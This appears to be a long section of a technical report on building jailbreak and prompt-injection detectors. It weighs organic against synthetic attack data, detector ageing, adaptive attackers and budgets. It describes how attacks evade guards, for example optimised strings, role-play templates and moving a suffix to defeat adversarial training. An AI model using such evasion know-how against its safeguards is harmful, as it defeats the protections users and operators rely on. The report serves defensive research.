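A few people write a large share of the attacks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums and similar sites, which 803 accounts had helped to create or share. Only 28 of those accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and they averaged nine prompts each. In a contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Here too, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and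 people could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others. The successes therefore probably contain far fewer than 8,648 strategies.

Prizes also shape what people submit. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had a prize pool of $171,800 and rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks, which encourages people to reuse attacks that work. Another, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so a detector trained on its winning entries would be trained on unusually short attacks.

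Bounty organizers also select their participants. To test their prototype, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 of 800 applicants, partly for their experience and partly for their ethical judgement, which real attackers may lack. Bounty hunters can also miss jailbreaks that others find. No bounty participant who attacked Cunningham and colleagues' cascade of two guard models found a jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to every target question, but experts outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

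Ordinary users seem to be less inventive. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) labelled about 5% of 2.2 million public conversations as jailbreak attempts. The attempts were barely more complex than normal conversations on measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and their complexity hardly changed over time. But the result is weak evidence about skilled attackers. The label depended on how toxic the user's messages were, so it could include a plain insult and leave out a polite request for help with a nerve agent.

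### Finding and labelling them

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so finding them takes a lot of reading. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched about 19,700 WildChat prompts. They had the model Mistral answer each one, used a moderation tool to flag harmful answers, and read the 1,200 prompts that produced flagged answers. They found 54 jailbreaks, or one for every 22 prompts they read. At that rate, a team would have to screen about 365,000 prompts and read 22,000 of them to find 1,000 jailbreaks.

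The search could also find only jailbreaks that worked on Mistral and produced answers the moderation tool recognised as harmful. Most logs have a similar gap. An attack enters the training data because a detector flagged it, a customer complained or an analyst happened to read it, so the data is least likely to include the attacks a team most needs.

Forum prompts are easier to find but still need filtering and editing. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in an existing collection and kept about 900. Many of the rejected prompts were role-play stories that worked for a single purpose, usually explicit content. Most of the prompts they kept contained no harmful request, so they had to add one.

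Privacy and security limit what data researchers can use and share. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test on model providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented it. For security reasons, Dziemian and colleagues gave their full data set only to two government institutes and published just 95 of the successful attacks.

### How a detector ages

Piet and colleagues built their data set to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. It covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from the forum collection.

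The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. They use 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random and inserted a different harmful request into each. They favoured templates with many votes or quickly rising votes, to imitate novices and experienced users.

After a language model with three billion parameters was fine-tuned on the first month of data, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

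Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this decline. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the labelled data collected so far. Nobody checked the labels after the first month. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, the same as one retrained with correct labels. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.8%.

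Self-labelling worked less well when the researchers changed the setup. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Setup | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Only one week of labelled data at the start | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| A model about a third of the size | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
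| Original model frozen, with a new classification layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the second and fourth rows, the detector did slightly worse after retraining on its own labels than with no retraining. The detector in the fourth row is the most similar to a probe, so a team with a probe may still need human labels. An attempt to save money by retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also failed, with 97.8% of attacks caught.

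The good result in the first row depends on jailbreaks changing slowly. Most of them reuse one of 76 templates, so a detector that has learned a template will encounter it many more times with new requests. The experiment shows that a detector can keep up with new templates, many of which are probably variants of familiar role-play strategies. But if the detector missed a strategy completely, it would label those attacks harmless, and retraining on those labels would teach it to keep missing them.

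### Catching attacks by what they do

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that needs no training on jailbreaks. It looks for prompts that got a harmful answer and uses a language model to separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. It then replaces that request with each of ten others, all for different kinds of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the original prompt was probably a reusable jailbreak.

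The monitor flagged about 1% of harmless prompts and caught 81.5% of the jailbreaks in the data set, far fewer than the retrained detector did. It did much better on two kinds of optimised attack that weren't in the data.

| Unseen attack | Caught by the monitor | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 59% | 12% |

The monitor caught four to five times as many of these attacks as the detector. Ten months of organic attacks had done little to prepare the detector for a strategy that none of them used. The monitor still missed about half of the attacks, partly because the language model had trouble separating the request from meaningless text. The monitor is also too expensive to run on every prompt, and it can only find attacks that have already worked. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for analysts, who could add them to the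 detector's training data.

Qian and colleagues similarly tested their monitor for unfamiliar attack methods as a supplement to other defenses. When they added it to MTK or Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the combination intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would have succeeded. However, the monitor is designed for a stream of attacks, which a team would first have to separate from ordinary traffic.

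### Updating a guard model in production

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the security company Sangfor reports how its guard model changed as new threats got past it. The company learns about new jailbreaks from customers, its red team, research papers and forums. It also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that are unlike anything in the training data. Analysts confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models use to generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

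Updating the model by hand took 40 to 90 hours per threat. The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It handled 14 of the 15 threats between April and June 2026 and failed on attacks in a language with little training data. The company still has a person confirm each threat, partly to stop attackers from planting misleading examples.

Ming and colleagues added six threats one at a time and tested each version of the model on examples that came mostly from real traffic. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

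| Threat, in the order added | Original model | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

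Training on earlier threats raised the scores on later ones by 3 to 11 points, and training on the later threats themselves raised them by another 11 to 74 points. The model therefore needed examples of each threat to do well. Three of the six threats are new topics rather than new strategies, which probably made training on earlier threats less helpful.

The role-play improvement came instead from training on harmless examples. The original model already caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. Training on both attacks and harmless role-play cut the false-positive rate to 1.7% and left the share of attacks caught almost unchanged. A team that collected only the attacks from its logs would have missed the harmless examples.

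### What a bounty's attacks added to one detector

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, trained a detector partly on their reports. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, describes the detector, a classifier with 560 million parameters trained on 68,935 examples. Most of the attacks come from a public synthetic data set, and 3,426 come from 0DIN's private feed.

These are the vendor's own results. On JailbreakBench, SusFactor had an AUC of 0.954, missing 12.1% of attacks and flagging 9.0% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.946, too close to tell which is better. On WildGuardTest, SusFactor's AUC was 0.878, lower than that of Mistral's moderation service (0.906) and the much larger guard model WildGuard (0.898). It missed 25.6% of harmful prompts there and flagged 12.2% of harmless ones.

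Silverstein and colleagues also trained a version without the private feed.

| Measure | With the feed | Without the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on JailbreakBench | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| Attacks missed on JailbreakBench | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged on JailbreakBench | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| AUC on WildGuardTest | 0.878 | 0.800 |

The feed clearly helped. The difference in miss rates exaggerates the benefit, because the version trained without the feed also flagged far fewer harmless prompts. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell sharply without the feed. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because each version was trained only once.

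The comparison doesn't show that the attacks helped because real people had submitted them. Nothing replaced the 3,426 examples, so the second version had fewer attacks overall as well as fewer from real use. The losses were also concentrated in optimised-string attacks. Without the feed, the miss rate was between 85% and 96% on three sets of these attacks, compared with 32% on PAIR. The feed contains attacks of this type, and the public data apparently had few or none. A program writes these strings, so a team could generate its own. A fairer test would replace the feed with 3,426 generated attacks that use the same strategies.

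### Estimating how many attacks use unseen strategies

A log of organic attacks can provide something that generated attacks can't, an estimate of how often attackers use strategies that aren't in the log. Suppose a team sorts 2,000 logged attacks by strategy and finds 40 strategies that appear exactly once (invented numbers). The chance that the next attack uses an unseen strategy is then about

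$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{40}{2000} = 2\%$$

where $n_1$ is the number of strategies seen once and $N$ is the number of attacks. This is the Good-Turing estimate. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, derived it for animal species and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

It works because any of the 2,000 attacks could have arrived last. In 40 of those cases, the last attack would have used a strategy that none of the others used. On average, the share of such cases equals the chance that an attack uses a new strategy after 1,999 others. In the simple learning-curve model described earlier, that chance is also the error of a learner that can handle each strategy after seeing it once.

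The 2% isn't a miss rate, because a detector may catch some unseen strategies. It is also only an estimate. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which uses the same method to check whether a sample of optimisation problems covers enough types of solution, includes an upper bound that holds whatever the frequencies are. At 95% confidence, the bound for this log is

$$0.02 + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/0.05)}{2000}} \approx 0.23$$

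The true figure is usually much closer to 2%, but a log of this size can't guarantee it.

The estimate depends heavily on the taxonomy. The table shows invented counts for the same 2,000 attacks.

| How the team sorts the attacks | Categories seen once | Estimated chance that the next attack is new |
|---|---|---|
| By family | 0 | 0% |
| By strategy | 40 | 2% |
| By variant | 300 | 15% |
| By exact wording | 1,900 | 95% |

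All four estimates can be correct, since each measures something different. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted 1,364 conversations into seven families, so the estimated chance of a new family can't be higher than 7 in 1,364, or about 0.5%. The estimate is low partly because the families are broad.

Good's method also assumes that the attacks are a random sample from a population that stays the same, and logs break this assumption. If every attacker tries each strategy twice, no strategy appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, so a team should count each attacker's use of a strategy only once. Strategies that always go unnoticed never enter the log. If they make up 10% of all attacks, the true chance of an unseen strategy in the example is about 12% rather than 2%. A new template can also spread through a forum in days, which changes the population after the team has sampled it.

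A team can check whether the population of attacks is changing by sorting its log by date. It calculates the estimate from the first 1,000 attacks, then counts how many of the next 100 use a strategy absent from those 1,000. If the estimate was 3% and the count is 15, the population is changing too fast for the estimate to be useful.

### When attackers respond to the detector

Which attacks are popular would change over time even if attackers knew nothing about the detector. The problem is harder when attackers notice which attacks it blocks and switch to others. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that attackers who adapt in this way have defeated many published defences.

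A learning curve assumes that the mix of attacks in the test doesn't change as the training data grows. In the invented example below, a detector faces only role-play and cipher attacks.

| Situation | Ciphers as a share of attacks | Role-play missed | Ciphers missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding data | 10% | 2% | 60% | 7.8% |
| After adding data, same attacks | 10% | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
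| After adding data, attackers respond | 50% | 1% | 50% | 25.5% |

The detector got better at catching both strategies, but the share of attacks it missed more than tripled. The learning curve would have predicted a miss rate of 5.9%, which would still be correct for the old test set but not for incoming attacks. Fitting the curve more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the mix of incoming attacks now depends on what the detector has learned.

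A curve may forecast everyday misuse reasonably well if most users copy popular templates and never adapt, as Creo and colleagues' results suggest. It is least reliable for the few skilled attackers who could do the most harm. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it, so their results apply only to users who don't adapt.

Keeping a detector up to date doesn't necessarily make it harder to evade. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over three years and found these to be largely separate problems. Retraining on newly labelled samples helped the detectors keep up with new malware, but attackers got past detectors hardened against evasion more often after this retraining. The detectors did well at both only when the researchers kept hardening them as they retrained them.

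### How attack and defence costs compare

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured what happens when attackers and defenders both use more compute. They fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters for classification tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack, GCG, added an optimised string to each input to make the classifier change its answer.

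Larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Adversarial training helped much more. Howe and colleagues attacked some of the training examples, added the attacked versions to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall.

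The attacker still had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep a 2% success rate. For example, if the attacker's computation grew as the defender's to the power 0.8 (an invented exponent), a defender who used ten times as much would force the attacker to use only 6.3 times as much. But larger models gained more from adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if that trend continues, defence could eventually require less computation than attack.

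Protection carried over to some new attacks but not others. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds its string at the end of the input. When GCG's string appeared nine-tenths of the way through the input instead, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, even though few people would call moving the string a new strategy.

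These experiments don't give a rate for jailbreak detectors, because most of the tasks had nothing to do with jailbreaks and GCG needs access to the classifier's internals, which most real attackers don't have. The design is still useful because Howe and colleagues attacked each version of the classifier afresh instead of reusing an old set of attacks, so their results include the attacker's response to each version.

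A team can do something similar with human red-teamers by measuring how long they take to break each version of a detector. Cunningham and colleagues recorded this for jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found four against the separate prompt and output classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Five jailbreaks are far too few to plot a curve, but a team that repeated the test after each large addition of training data could see whether the detector took longer to break.

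## Dividing a budget between synthetic and organic attacks

Synthetic attacks are much cheaper than organic ones, but they can leave out things that real attackers do. A team with a fixed budget therefore often has to choose between synthetic attacks, which reduce the miss rate after little spending but leave it high, and organic attacks, which take more money to reduce it but can bring it lower.

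### An invented example

Suppose an organic attack costs $20 and a synthetic one costs $0.02, labels included. The team measures the miss rate on fresh organic attacks in both cases. After training on $n$ organic or $m$ synthetic attacks, it is

$$E_{\text{organic}}(n) = 4\% + 16\% \cdot \left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{-0.5}$$

$$E_{\text{synthetic}}(m) = 10\% + 10\% \cdot \left(\frac{m}{1000}\right)^{-0.5}$$

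| Budget | Organic attacks | Miss rate | Synthetic attacks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100 | 54.6% | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 20.0% | 1 million | 10.3% |
| $200,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% | 10 million | 10.1% |
| $2 million | 100,000 | 5.6% | 100 million | 10.0% |

The team should buy synthetic attacks if its budget is below the point where the curves cross, near $137,000, and organic attacks if its budget is above it. The crossing point depends heavily on the synthetic floor.

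| Synthetic floor | Budget at which organic attacks become better |
|---|---|
| 12% | $77,000 |
| 10% | $137,000 |
| 8% | $307,000 |
| 6% | $1.23 million |
| 4% | Never |

With these exponents, halving the distance between the two floors quadruples the budget at which the curves cross. The price of synthetic attacks matters much less, because the synthetic curve is almost flat near the crossing. If they cost ten times as much, the crossing would fall only from $137,000 to $125,000. This team would therefore gain far more from a generator that covers more of what attackers do than from a cheaper one.

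### Budgets in other kinds of training

None of the studies described here compares the two curves for a jailbreak detector. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared them for preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked and is used to train chatbots. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair one or two cents. They used a judge model to compare the trained chatbots' answers with reference answers.

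On the helpfulness task, synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell slightly. The best human data barely helped at $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, it was still behind for all three models at $13,000, the largest budget tested.

Human data wasn't always good, either. Training on one dataset of human preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse. Jailbreaks collected from forums could similarly make a detector worse if nobody checks them.

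Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied fact checking and answering questions about a passage, and estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% hurt performance a lot. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones instead of none reliably improved the results.

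They then added 200 human examples to synthetic training sets and calculated how many more synthetic examples would have had the same effect. The median estimate ranged from 237 on one data set to 36,901 on another. At the invented prices above, 200 organic attacks cost $4,000 and 36,901 synthetic ones cost $738, so synthetic attacks would still be cheaper.

But that calculation uses a logarithmic curve, which has no limit, so it always gives some number of synthetic examples that would be enough. On the data set with the highest median, a quarter of the estimates were above 813,000. Ashok and May suggest that human data may allow performance on that data set that synthetic data can't reach. If so, the synthetic curve has a floor, and the estimates are meaningless below it.

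### Why the synthetic floor can be higher

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) study classifiers that are trained only on synthetic data and then applied to real data. They distinguish three cases by how much of the real data the generator could have produced.

| Case | What it would mean for attacks | What unlimited synthetic data guarantees |
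|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | The generator can produce every attack that people write | Low error on real attacks, if the classifier is flexible enough |
| Partial coverage | The generator never produces some of them | Nothing about the attacks it leaves out |
| No coverage | Real attacks always differ from generated ones in some way | Nothing about any real attack |

Even with full coverage, the detector can improve slowly if the generator rarely writes attacks that are common in real use. Suppose no attack is more than, say, 20 times as common in real use as in the synthetic data. Leaving aside the classifier's own limitations, the proven bound on the extra error then shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, the same rate as for real training data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Under a weaker condition that limits only the average square of that ratio, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/8}$,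 and halving it takes 256 times as much data. The actual error may fall faster than either bound.

If the generator covers only some attack strategies, the gap can persist however much synthetic data the team adds. As an invented example, suppose 10% of real attacks use strategies that the generator never writes, and the detector misses 2% of the others. Its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, depending on how many of the uncovered attacks it catches. A synthetic test set can't narrow that range, because it leaves out the same strategies.

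Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that small changes to an input can't abruptly change the classifier's score or the correct label. The extra error is then at most the probability that a real input lies too far from every synthetic input that the classifier classifies correctly. This fits the transfer from GCG to Adaptive, since both attacks append optimised strings.

The main experiment by Odunlami and colleagues used photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. Four image generators recreated the photographs from captions, producing 32,200 synthetic images. A neural network could tell the real photographs from the synthetic images almost perfectly, which suggests that the generators covered little of the real data in the theory's strict sense. To show how bad the worst case can be, the researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic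 images and deliberately mislabelled photographs. It misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic images but 99.25% of real ones.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier. Across 90 networks trained only on synthetic images, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on photographs too, and for one generator a linear fit explained 92% of the variation. A synthetic test may therefore help a team rank its designs. But Odunlami and colleagues call synthetic error an unreliable guide to real performance and recommend keeping real data for validation.

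The link between the two errors may be weaker for jailbreaks. Each synthetic image imitated a particular photograph, but an attack generator may have no example of the strategy it needs to imitate. Attackers also change their strategies to get past a detector, unlike the bears in the photographs. And the theory assumes that the same rule labels real and synthetic inputs, which is false if a generator softens a harmful request and keeps the label "attack".

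### Synthetic attacks first, organic attacks second

A team can also train on synthetic attacks first and on organic ones afterwards. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, found a formula for the error of image models trained in this order:

$$E(n,s) = \delta\,(\gamma + n^{-\alpha})\,s^{-\beta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of synthetic images, $s$ is the number of real ones, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. For a fixed $s$, more synthetic images can't bring the error below $\delta\gamma s^{-\beta}$, but more real images lower this floor. If $\beta$ were 0.3 (an invented value), ten times as many real images would halve the floor. Mikami and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to decide what to do next. If the floor is above the target, the team should change how it generates data instead of generating more.

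The formula applies when the second stage retrains the whole network. In earlier theory, which kept part of the network frozen, the errors from the two stages added up, so real data couldn't remove the error left by the first stage. A team that freezes most of its guard model after the synthetic stage might face the same limit.

The closest measured case for guard models is Libra-Guard, which judges whether a chatbot's answer to a Chinese prompt is unsafe. In *Libra*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained it on about 240,000 examples with synthetic prompts, then on about 18,000 with prompts they call real, which came from a public data set. Adding more synthetic data raised accuracy from 83.5% to 86.5%. With the smallest set of real prompts, the model scored 82.5% after synthetic pretraining and 67.5% without it. With the largest set, the pretrained model reached 87.5%, although the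 main results give 86.5% for what appears to be the same model.

The next table shows accuracy on each part of the test with the full amount of data.

| Training | Real prompts | Synthetic prompts | Translated prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 85.0% | 77.0% | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Synthetic only | 85.1% | 78.9% | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| Both mixed together | 85.5% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 84.9% |
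| Synthetic, then real | 85.3% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 86.5% |

Adding the synthetic stage raised accuracy by six percentage points on synthetic prompts but by 0.3 points on real ones. The gain on real prompts amounts to about four of the 1,262 test examples, too few to rule out chance. Synthetic data clearly helped when real data was scarce, but with 18,000 real examples, most of the benefit was on prompts like those in the synthetic training set.

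Libra measures content safety in Chinese and doesn't test held-out attack strategies. Its real examples also aren't organic attacks as defined here, because language models wrote all the answers and GPT-4o settled the labels. It supports training on synthetic data first, but it doesn't show how many organic attacks a team should buy.

### Forecasting the result of a mixture

Fitting a separate curve to each source doesn't show how well the sources work together. *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources* (Hashimoto, 2021) fitted a single rational function (one polynomial divided by another) to a few training runs with different amounts and proportions of data. Its predictions had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 on two standard tasks, even far beyond the fitted range, and about 0.83 on translation and question answering.

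An invented function of this kind shows why a mixture could beat either source alone. The miss rate, in percentage points, is

$$E(n,m) = 2 + \frac{10{,}000}{n + m/100 + 200} + \frac{3{,}000}{n + 200}$$

The first fraction represents what the detector can learn from either source, such as recognising harmful topics. In this fraction, 100 synthetic attacks count as one organic attack. The second fraction represents the habits of real attackers, which the detector can learn only from organic attacks. The table uses the same prices as before.

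| Budget | All synthetic | All organic | Best mixture | Share of budget for organic attacks in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25.3% | 45.3% | 25.3% | 7% |
| $20,000 | 18.0% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 63% |
| $200,000 | 17.1% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 68% |

At $20,000, a detector trained on the best mixture misses far fewer attacks than one trained on either source alone. The best proportions change with the budget, so a team that reused the proportions from a $2,000 trial would buy too few organic attacks at $20,000. *AutoScale* (2024) reports the same problem when training language models on several kinds of text. It finds the best proportions at small scales and extrapolates how they will change. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate method that also accounts for model size.

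Adding data to a real mixture can raise the error, which this function cannot represent. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) warns that adding a source can lower accuracy. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives an error bound that first falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows, and reports the same U shape in experiments with small photographs and brain scans. In one version of its theory, the best amount of synthetic data grows only about sixfold when the amount of real data grows tenfold. Adding synthetic data without limit would be best only if the generator were perfect.

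Banerjee and colleagues tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. This may be because even a small share of the money buys many synthetic examples. With 95% of the budget spent on human data, there were still about seven synthetic helpfulness examples for every human one. At the hypothetical attack prices used here, splitting the money evenly would buy 1,000 synthetic attacks for every organic one. To offset this imbalance, a team can give organic attacks more weight or, as in Libra, train on them last.

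### Testing a synthetic data set with few organic attacks

Before paying for a large synthetic data set, a team can check whether a sample of it helps. The team trains one detector on its existing data and another on the same data plus the sample, sets both to the same false-positive rate, and compares how many organic attacks each catches.

Suppose, with invented counts, that the test uses 200 unrelated organic attacks, and the second detector catches 18 that the first missed but misses six that the first caught. If the synthetic data made no difference, either detector would be equally likely to be the one that caught each of those 24 attacks. The second would then have only a 1.1% chance of catching 18 or more of them, so the synthetic data probably helped.

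If the result is unclear, the team can't keep adding attacks and repeating the calculation until it gets the answer it wants, because each repetition is another chance of a false positive. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that does allow more data. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the synthetic data makes a difference. If it makes none, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. The team approves the synthetic data if the gambler reaches $10. If the current batch of real examples looks unpromising, the team moves on to a new one and carries over the gambler's winnings or losses.

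In a simulated classification task, the method approved 61% of useful synthetic data sets and 2.7% of useless ones. Testing a useful set took 1,024 real examples on average, counting the useful sets that were never approved. That many organic attacks would cost about $20,000 at the invented price. In a task of predicting radio signal strength, the method approved 46% of useful sets after 50 test maps, so the number of real examples needed depends heavily on the task.

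The method assumes that useless synthetic data is equally likely to help or hurt by any given amount. This is always true if the team only counts attacks as caught or missed. The method also assumes that synthetic data never makes a model worse on average. That is doubtful for detectors, because generated prompts sometimes lowered the F1 of Ilin and colleagues' classifier. Tao and colleagues tested another method that needs neither assumption, but it usually required more real examples.

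None of these experiments used text. With jailbreaks, a team should count all test attacks that share a strategy as one piece of evidence.

### Test set, seeds or training data

Organic attacks can test a detector, serve as examples for a generator to imitate, or go straight into the training data. The evidence is strongest for testing. Alfano and colleagues' probe did much worse on conversations from deployment than on those from its own red-teaming campaign. In the invented example with separate curves, a team could spend $10,000 of its $20,000 on 500 organic test attacks. This would halve its synthetic training set but raise the miss rate only from 10.3% to 10.4%. Without organic test attacks, the team wouldn't know that the synthetic floor was 10%.

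Good evidence also supports using organic attacks as seeds, at least for strategies the seeds contain. Imitations of observed attacks clearly improved the guard models in *Rapid Response* and at Sangfor. Real prompts can also make generated ones more realistic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers matched the style of synthetic prompts to that of real ones, because freely generated prompts tend to be too clean and uniform. The model's smaller version had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, although that score doesn't show how much the matching contributed.

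There is less evidence for buying organic attacks mainly as training data. 0DIN's private feed improved its detector, but nobody tested whether generated attacks would have worked as well. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, ten months of mostly template-based attacks did little to prepare a detector for optimised ones. Developers also differ widely in the mix they use. HaloGuard's training data is mostly synthetic, whereas *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model with 464,092 training examples, of which only 1.14% contain text its team generated. Training directly on organic attacks makes most sense once adding synthetic data no longer improves results on an organic test set.

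A team has to keep its seeds and its test attacks separate. If it keeps collecting attacks, it can use the newest ones for testing and move the older ones into the generator or the training data.
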